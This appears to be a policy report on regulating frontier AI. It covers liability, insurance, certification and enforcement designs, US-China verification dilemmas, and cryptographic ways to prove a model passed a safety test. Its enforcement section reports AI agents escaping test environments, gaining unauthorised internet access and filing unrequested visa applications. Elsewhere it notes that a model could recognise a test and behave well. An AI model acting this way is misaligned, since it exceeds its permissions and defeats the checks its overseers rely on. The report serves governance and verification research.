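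The scheme also depends on companies reporting incidents promptly. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) reported in October that the incident prompted the first action of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The task force told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been slow to report some incidents.

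Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, is considering a mandatory reporting system. The United States may therefore require incident reports without requiring approval before release.

The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would also rely mainly on warnings. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model is safe enough to release, as Sexton points out, so the release would go ahead if the IVO missed the danger.

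### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they volunteer for private certification. A government commission would license several private certifiers, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its standards and be audited once a year.

The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a developer's own use of its models. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the company.

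Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue a telephone company merely because the fraudster used a phone, and he thinks AI will have so many uses that its developers can't reasonably pay for every misuse either. He notes that only about half the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the government's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. But his proposal would not replace lawsuits with a compensation scheme, so someone harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified model might get nothing unless the customer could pay.

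Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to use this power against a certifier that covered most of the industry, because doing so would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

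Private certifiers might work faster than a government agency and attract more experts. Politicians would also find it harder to single out a company, since the commission would oversee the certifiers rather than approve models itself. However, a developer could release a dangerous model without a certificate and accept the risk of lawsuits.

Ball suggests compromises, such as limiting full protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would still have a financial reason to prevent larger incidents, at least up to the value of their assets.

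### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. But for the same reason, the insurer can demand precautions before it agrees to cover the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the precautions outweigh the carelessness, and argues that a well-designed insurance requirement could make frontier developers safer. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

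His preferred law would apply to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because such an insurer would have little reason to challenge its owner.

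Insurers probably won't offer this much cover by themselves. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few to cover developers for up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of about 6–10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

Governments could encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company they would own together. If developers didn't form one, governments could force insurers to share the risk. Both arrangements have precedents in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its prices partly on what the inspectors find. An AI insurer could likewise inspect a developer's security and refuse cover until the developer fixed any weakness the inspection found. If the law prohibited training or release without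 insurance, this refusal would stop the developer from going ahead, just as a regulator's would.

Insurance leaves much of the largest losses uncovered. In the earlier example of a $20 billion developer and a $100 billion accident, a $2 billion policy would raise the money available to victims to at most $22 billion. The main benefit would come from the inspections. Trout acknowledges that insurance works poorly for harms spread over many people or with no clear cause, such as the effects of propaganda.

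The insurer would also have to understand the danger. Trout finds that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they recognise but can't measure well. However, they have suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns. He notes that governments did not foresee these either.

A single insurer covering every frontier developer might keep safety standards low. Under the negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry, so the insurer could save money by discouraging all the developers from raising that standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for the risks that the insurance covers.

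Compulsory insurance fits badly with Ball's full legal protection. If certified developers didn't have to pay for misuse, their insurer would have little reason to prevent it. Insurance fits better with Ball's $500 million limit, because developers would remain liable for larger incidents, which the insurance could cover.

### Published frameworks with federal minimum standards

ARI starts from the safety frameworks that several states already require large developers to publish. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks, covering five areas:

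- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- AI that automates AI research
- harmful manipulation
- models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control

Government examiners would assess whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. If a framework required tests every three months, an examiner would check that the tests had taken place and consider whether three months was too long to wait. IVOs could later take over some of the checks on whether developers followed their frameworks, but only the government could decide whether a framework was adequate.

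The regulator would update the standards regularly, using research and developers' best practices. It could change the technical requirements but could not lower the margin of safety. This restriction would prevent developers from abandoning commitments when competition increased, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The restriction could also make a precaution hard to remove if the regulator had overestimated the danger.

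ARI's plan would cover models that a company deploys only internally, as well as those it releases. Every three months, developers would report confidentially how far they had automated their own research, and they would report any major change within four business days. These reports could warn officials if models were improving faster than the regulator could update its standards.

The plan would require every framework to state when the developer must stop development or deployment, but would not require approval for each model. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the dispute. ARI sets no deadline for settling disputes, so a long one could delay a model as much as a slow licensing process would. An unsafe model could still reach the public if nobody noticed a reason to stop it.

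Developers would remain liable even if they met every standard, and the system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Of the four designs, ARI's covers the most stages of a model's life. It also requires the most work from government examiners, and the existing American centre is small and understaffed.

The table compares who would do the checking in each design, what could stop a release, and whether developers would still be liable when customers misused their models.

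| Design | Who checks | What could stop a release | Liability for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval plus incident reports | A public authority | The authority's refusal | Unchanged |
| Certification | Private certifiers | Nothing, because developers can decline to take part | Mostly removed for certified developers |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | Lack of insurance, if the law forbids release without it | Unchanged, with the insurer paying up to a limit |
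| Federal minimum standards | Government examiners, later with private help | A stopping rule in the framework or an emergency order | Unchanged |

### What later enforcement has done so far

The breaches of July 2026 were an early test of reactive enforcement. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC disclosed an investigation of AI companies on 30 September, one day after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed. According to Infobae, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October. By 4 November, it had taken no formal action against either company.

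An investigation can put pressure on a company even without a penalty. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The investigation also includes METR, which analysed safety incidents for both companies. Investigators may learn a lot from METR's records, but outside evaluators could become more cautious about what they write down.

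Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harms children. Courts are better suited to this more familiar kind of harm than to a possible catastrophe, because the states can point to a known product and a company with money to pay damages.

The European Commission first used its new powers within a month of receiving them, when its AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

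In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches, and it received their replies on 24 November. It had imposed no penalty when KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported on the case. Unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January.

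The AI Act exempts some research, so the companies may dispute whether it covers accidents during testing. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks. If the Commission can fine a developer for poor risk assessment, it can act before anyone is seriously injured.

Enforcement has been slow compared with the technology. The FTC sent its demands three months after the Hugging Face breach, and the European investigations may not begin until six months after it. In the meantime, another OpenAI model gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September. Only the companies' own pauses came soon enough to affect the next training runs. Investigations may still establish facts that help regulators design better checks, and a large fine could make other developers more careful.

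Checks before release and later enforcement may also begin to support each other. Companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is voluntary, but the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised these audits and did not carry them out might face a penalty under existing law.

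## Why would a rival state doubt a check, and what have the United States and China agreed?

A government may refuse to hold back its own developers unless it believes its rivals are holding back theirs. A simple example of this assurance dilemma shows how confident the government would need to be.

Suppose two states can each either hold back AI development until models pass agreed checks or race ahead without the checks. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the states, in invented units.

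| This state's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 7 | 4 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but a state that holds back alone gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. Two states that would both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each sees only a 50% chance that the other will hold back.

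### Five claims a rival could doubt

Suppose the US government tells China that the hypothetical model Heron has passed its safety check. China can rely on this only if it believes five separate claims.

| Claim | How it could be false | What would help China believe it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no undeclared model | A secret project is training something more dangerous | Knowing where America's AI chips are and what they are doing |
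| Testers ran the agreed test | Officials skipped it or left out the hard questions | Observers, or records that nobody can forge |
| The tested model is the one in use | The developer tested a weaker version, or removed safeguards afterwards | A way to match the two models without copying the weights |
| The test measures danger | The test misses the danger, or the model recognised the test and behaved well | Research that both countries accept |
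| A failure would have stopped the model | The government would have ignored a bad result | A history of refusals that cost the United States something |

Cryptography and secure hardware may help show that testers ran the right test on the right model. They do much less to rule out an undeclared model, because that requires showing that no such model exists anywhere in the country. Intelligence agencies have misjudged rival states' weapons before. In the late 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and Western governments later failed for years to uncover a huge Soviet biological weapons programme.

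The two governments may also disagree about what counts as danger. The question sets in China's national standard mostly concern what a model writes, while the voluntary American review mostly concerns hacking. Even if a model passed one government's check without cheating, the result might not address the other government's main fear.

The hardest thing to show is what would have happened if a model had failed its check. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, which is some evidence of how OpenAI responds to failures but little evidence of whether a government would give up a military model that its generals wanted.

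Small doubts about each claim add up. If China is 90% sure of each one, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true. At 85% each, that falls to 44%, too low for restraint in the example above.

### Why proof exposes secrets

States rarely let rivals inspect them, even though inspection is the obvious way to address a rival's doubts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reviews research on why. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that access which proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when a state can't learn enough from outside and its inspectors have to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work happen side by side.

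Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and looks different from civilian buildings, so a rival can count silos from a distance. But a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting the factory around it may expose trade secrets unrelated to weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls also blocked one.

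AI has some features of both. A large data centre is easy to notice because it needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity and cooling. But its owner can use the same chips for commercial products, intelligence analysis or military work. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, inspectors could also learn how quickly the country can gather computing power in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are, and how its best laboratory trains models.

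### How much checking is enough?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted, in principle, inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

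Science alone couldn't settle the number of inspections, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret nuclear tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections would have about a 31% chance of finding at least one test, while three would have about a 14% chance. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Whether either chance is high enough depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do, how much a cheat would fear getting caught, and how much spying the inspected country would tolerate.

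Politicians can also use technical doubts to defeat an agreement they dislike, a point Daley draws from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of evasion as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and what a cheat would suffer if caught. The method was real, but the physics did not determine how much proof each side demanded.

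An AI agreement would raise similar disputes. Governments would have to decide the smallest hidden training run that inspectors must be able to find, how likely they must be to find it, and how to count a run that a developer splits between several countries. They would also have to agree on when better algorithms had made the limit obsolete.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that these problems reinforce each other:

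1. A state fears what its rival could learn from monitoring, so it restricts the data it shares.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government use this uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid.

AI could make this worse, because software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets. Routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity records, they might show when its next model will be ready. A state also has to consider what future software could extract from data it hands over today.

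Daley concludes that technically better monitoring can leave less room for agreement. Suppose a rival needs at least 40 units of data to trust a state, and the state is willing to share up to 50, so they can agree on any amount in between. New software doubles what the rival can detect from each unit, so the rival needs only 20. But if the software also triples what each unit reveals about the state's secrets, the state will share only about 17, and agreement becomes impossible. If the software only doubled what each unit reveals, the state would share up to 25 and they could still agree.

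Daley's conclusion therefore holds only if monitoring technology improves much faster at uncovering secrets than at catching violations. He doesn't measure either rate, so his argument is a plausible warning about what could happen.

Daley's main proposal is that monitoring systems should have "filterability", which means separating the evidence of compliance from everything else. A filtered system might report only whether a training run exceeded the limit, and let the inspected state verify what the system had collected and kept. If this worked, each unit of data would reveal fewer secrets, so the state could safely share more. Daley accepts that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile government. The research he cites reduced leakage in six limited tasks, and no filter can stop a spy agency from combining the results with its own information.

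He also proposes that experts test the monitoring system by attacking it in agreed scenarios. They would disclose their funding and publish how uncertain their results are, and independent teams would repeat the tests. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever agreement was close, but it would also give them accurate figures to quote. If the experts found that the system missed 10% of hidden runs, politicians would still have to decide whether 10% was acceptable.

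Joint testing could at least give both sides the same figures. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI is changing too quickly for such a long process, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. He expects his proposals to slow the cycle of mistrust but not end it. Filtering seems the most promising proposal because it addresses the fear of espionage that starts the cycle.

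### Warning has to come before training ends

Daley's main example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Both countries can keep developing AI, but each gets some warning of what the other is about to build, which reduces the risk of surprise.

The warning is useful only if it arrives in time. Suppose a state secretly starts a 100-day training run. Inspectors need 30 days to confirm a suspicion, and governments need another 20 to agree on a response and stop the run, so inspectors have to notice it by day 50. If they receive records every 30 days, they could notice it on day 30, with 20 days to spare. If they receive records every 90 days, they could notice it on day 90 but would not confirm it until day 120, 20 days after training ended.

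By then, the state could have copied the weights to places inspectors would never find. The rival would know it had fallen behind, but could no longer stop the model from being built. It could only strengthen its defences, try to catch up or punish the violation. Fear of punishment might deter some states, but probably not one that expected the model to give it a decisive advantage.

Daley therefore wants inspectors to receive evidence during training and to have a quick way to investigate suspicions. Governments would agree on the penalties beforehand, starting with stricter inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. This arrangement would still miss improvements that come from extra computation during use.

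### When neither side wants restraint

Verification can help a state that prefers mutual restraint but is tempted to cheat. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 12 instead of 7, while the other values in the first table stay the same. Cheating in secret is then worth more than mutual restraint, which is worth 10. But if the rival discovers the cheating early, it starts racing too, and the cheating state gets 4. If the chance of early discovery is above 25%, cheating is worth less than 10 on average, and the state does better by keeping its promise.

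A country that expects to win the race and stay ahead permanently would prefer racing to mutual restraint, even if inspectors could prove that its rival was complying perfectly. It would also have little reason to accept Daley's weaker bargain, an exchange of warnings, because warning its rival would help the rival catch up. Daley thinks such an exchange is most plausible when neither country can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

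Both governments may also have little interest in restraint if they think the danger is small, if each expects to win, or if a third country would overtake them while they waited. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before another country did.

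American officials have often described losing the race as the greater danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). This view makes sense if the winner can control what it builds, but if the winner might lose control, even the leader could be safer with mutual restraint. Much of the disagreement over whether a treaty is possible is about whether governments worry more about losing the race or losing control of AI.

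### Two possible bargains

Rival states might reach an agreement before one of them deploys a very powerful AI system. Suppose a state learns that its rival will probably be able to deploy such a system within two years. It could accept this, threaten the rival with sanctions or sabotage, or negotiate. If it accepted, it might have to live with a system whose purposes and level of safety the rival alone had chosen, while threats could lead to war.

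The two states could instead agree that nobody will deploy the system until its developers have proved that it pursues the intended goals. They would also agree on what it may do. Medical research would probably be uncontroversial, but research in physics could produce new weapons as well as new sources of energy. To make these promises believable, each state might let the other inspect its training data, give notice of large experiments, or install controls that prevent the system from running without both states' permission.

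Unlike a safety test alone, this bargain would address the rival's fear of how the system will be used. But nobody yet knows how to prove that such a system has the right goals, and it's unclear whether any of these measures would convince the rival. The timing is also difficult, because the leader would have to accept limits just when it was closest to winning.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose stopping much earlier. Their draft treaty of November 2025 aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. They think this could take decades. The treaty would restrict training runs by size:

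| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |

These limits are strict. The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. By Scher and colleagues' figures, it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could still use existing models.

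The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely enough to require approval. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

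A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty. Member states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

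A limit on the size of training runs avoids having to prove that a test measures danger, because it forbids large runs whatever the model can do. But it makes hidden chips much more important. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. They therefore reject voluntary declarations in favour of a thorough search, but Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that each country will resist giving the other that kind of access.

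Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these losses and risks. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or expects a secret project to defeat the treaty, could reasonably disagree. In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the limits would work if governments adopted them immediately, but warned that better algorithms and the spread of chips would weaken them. They acknowledged that the political will did not exist, and suggested starting with transparency and other steps to build confidence.

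### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents. They held an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs,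 although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could improve each country's checks, but Bessent did not promise to test every model or to hold back one that failed.

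Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

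Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers once to "any military decisions" but elsewhere only to major operations. If the agreement covers only major operations, an army might use AI to choose thousands of minor targets without human involvement, as long as it didn't call any of them a major operation.

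None of these commitments gives either country a published way to verify that the other is restraining its AI.

| Commitment | What the other country can see | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether anyone sends a warning or answers one | Whether the other side reports every serious incident, or describes it truthfully |
| Regular dialogue | Whether officials attend | Whether the talks change how anyone builds AI |
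| Exchange of testing practices | Which documents arrive | Whether developers follow them, or whether a bad result stops a release |
| People involved in military decisions | Public statements and perhaps written rules | Whether a person really made a particular decision |

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, so the assurance dilemma would arise again during the crisis. Technical evidence such as the agents' records would help, but the company might not want to reveal how its systems worked.

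The United States and China are still competing while they talk. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14–15 December, according to a 4 December Dnews report, *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. According to AsiaOne, they will probably decide there on tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

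### What rivals could safely work on together

Rivals can cooperate on safety without much trust. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing important secrets, and both countries benefited from fewer accidents. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

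Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for similar opportunities in AI. They consider whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to cause harm. They find that it would be easier to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

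| Area | Why cooperation could be fairly safe | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Measuring how much computation a model used does not make the model more capable | A rival could learn about sensitive hardware or hide a flaw in the system |
| Protocols | Experts can write down practices that both sides already know | A country could promote rules that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Some testing software reveals nothing sensitive | A rival could use shared computers or tools to build stronger models |
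| Evaluations | Tests for bias or false statements need few secrets | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help a rival develop them |

A hidden flaw, or backdoor, is especially dangerous in verification because a state that helped design a monitoring system could secretly include a way to make a forbidden training run look permitted. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws. This would make a backdoor harder to hide, but it might not reveal one in a chip, and states might want to keep parts of the system secret.

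The exchange that Bessent expects between American and Chinese officials would be safest if it covered procedures, such as when to test a model, who should review the results and how to keep the tests contained. The officials would have good reason not to share test questions about making pathogens, or the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out joint work on evaluations, but the two countries would need to choose the subject more carefully.

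Experts outside government can explore some of this before governments commit. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of meetings at think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss shared dangers. Bucknall and colleagues report that one such dialogue, between Western and Chinese academics, identified verification as a promising subject for cooperation.

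They also propose that countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident and on what to report about one. The United States and China could do this without showing each other any models, and they need an agreement like this before either can know when to use their new channel.

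## How could a state prove a check was done without revealing the model?

Suppose State A has to show State B that the hypothetical model Heron passed an agreed safety test. A won't hand over Heron's weights because B could copy them, and B won't hand over all its test questions because A could train Heron to answer them. The two states could follow the seven steps below, each of which rules out one way of cheating but leaves another open.

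### Step 1: Agree the test and the pass mark

In this example, the test has 1,000 tasks about making dangerous pathogens, and Heron passes if it gives useful help with no more than five. The states also have to agree on how much computing time Heron gets, which tools it can use and whether testers switch off its safeguards. Otherwise A could choose conditions that make Heron look harmless.

Even friendly organisations need time to carry out a confidential check. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined rehearsed one with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the rehearsal took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, although the computers needed only 71 seconds. Rival governments would have far more to negotiate.

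The later steps show only that A ran the agreed test honestly, so the remaining doubt is whether the test measures danger.

### Step 2: Publish a fingerprint of the weights

Before the test, A publishes a hash of Heron's weights. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from the hash, or to make a different file with the same hash. B can therefore check later whether A has swapped the model, without learning anything useful about the weights. A should also publish hashes of Heron's safeguards and the software that runs it, because both affect what users get.

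Hashing takes little computation because the computer reads the file only once, and programmers already hash files every day. But if A corrects a minor fault in Heron, the new hash looks as different from the old one as an unrelated model's hash would. This is a problem because developers often modify a model between an outside evaluation and its release. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest secure version records that could show how much a model has changed, but these are harder to build than a simple hash.

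B still can't be sure that the fingerprint belongs to the model it cares about, because A may have fingerprinted a weak model that it never intends to use.

### Step 3: Run the test on equipment both states trust

A state could fake the results of a test run on its own computers, but running the test on another state's computers could let that state copy the model's weights. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected environment on a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software it is running.

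Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties can use an attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign records. It also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes.
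3. A and B each build the same software from its public source code and check that their hashes match the signed ones.
4. Each also sends the chip a new random number to include in the signed record, so nobody can pass off an old record as a new one.
5. If everything matches, A sends its encrypted weights and B sends its encrypted questions.

A might also want to hide part of the program that runs Heron. Trask and colleagues would allow this if the hidden part could use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

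Enclaves slow recent AI chips only slightly. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% on Nvidia's H100. An earlier enclave prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), ran on ordinary processors and produced about two tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the difference came from the processors, though the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

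Enclaves are less ready for the largest models, which run on many chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged them better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to whole frontier training runs.

The main doubt is whether B can trust the chip. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantees hold unless the chip maker and the company that owns the computer work together to break them. Businesses may reasonably accept that risk, but a government could order both companies to cooperate. The lowest layers of software are also secret, so B can't rebuild them and has to trust the manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand a well-resourced state.

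The two states could repeat the test on a second make of chip. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more believable but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each make has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised is only 1%, so the same false result is unlikely to appear on both. But there is a 19% chance that at least one is compromised, and one is enough to leak the weights or the questions.

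### Step 4: Include questions that B kept secret

B supplies 400 of the 1,000 tasks in secret, so A can't train Heron on them. B publishes a hash of these tasks before the test, which prevents it from substituting harder ones later. The enclave decrypts the tasks only in its protected memory.

Secret tasks also pose risks for A. The tasks might be unfair, or B's scoring program might secretly encode information about Heron in its output. A can inspect the program beforehand, and a joint panel could examine a random sample of the tasks afterwards. If 10% of B's tasks were unfair, a sample of 40 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one. B would have to replace the tasks the panel had seen.

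B can't be certain that its questions stayed secret. If A obtained them through a flaw in the enclave, Heron's next score might look better than it should.

### Step 5: Disclose only the agreed result

The enclave signs a statement containing the hash of Heron, the hash of the test and the word "pass" or "fail". In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the parties publish this statement in a public log. The enclave then erases its memory and shuts down.

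A can calculate the most that B could learn from the result itself. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 0 to 1,000 about 10. A model with 100 billion weights of eight bits each contains 800 billion bits, so B can't reconstruct Heron from a few scores. But if B included a task that only a model trained on A's military secrets could solve, even a pass or fail might reveal whether A had used those secrets. The states should therefore agree on the subject of the secret tasks and limit how often B can run the test.

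Information can also leak in other ways. After the 2024 rehearsal, participants said that agreeing on the computation had revealed a lot of technical detail. The organisers also warned that if an evaluation used many chips, the timing of messages between the chips might reveal something about the model.

B now knows that the fingerprinted model passed, provided the hardware was sound. It doesn't know which model A is using.

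### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce B's dependence on the chip maker by letting A prove that Heron produced a particular answer without showing B the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the main stages in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights that lets it prove facts about them later. It then expresses Heron's calculations as equations. B sends random challenges, and if the equations don't hold, A has only a tiny chance of answering consistently. One common method can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds of challenges.

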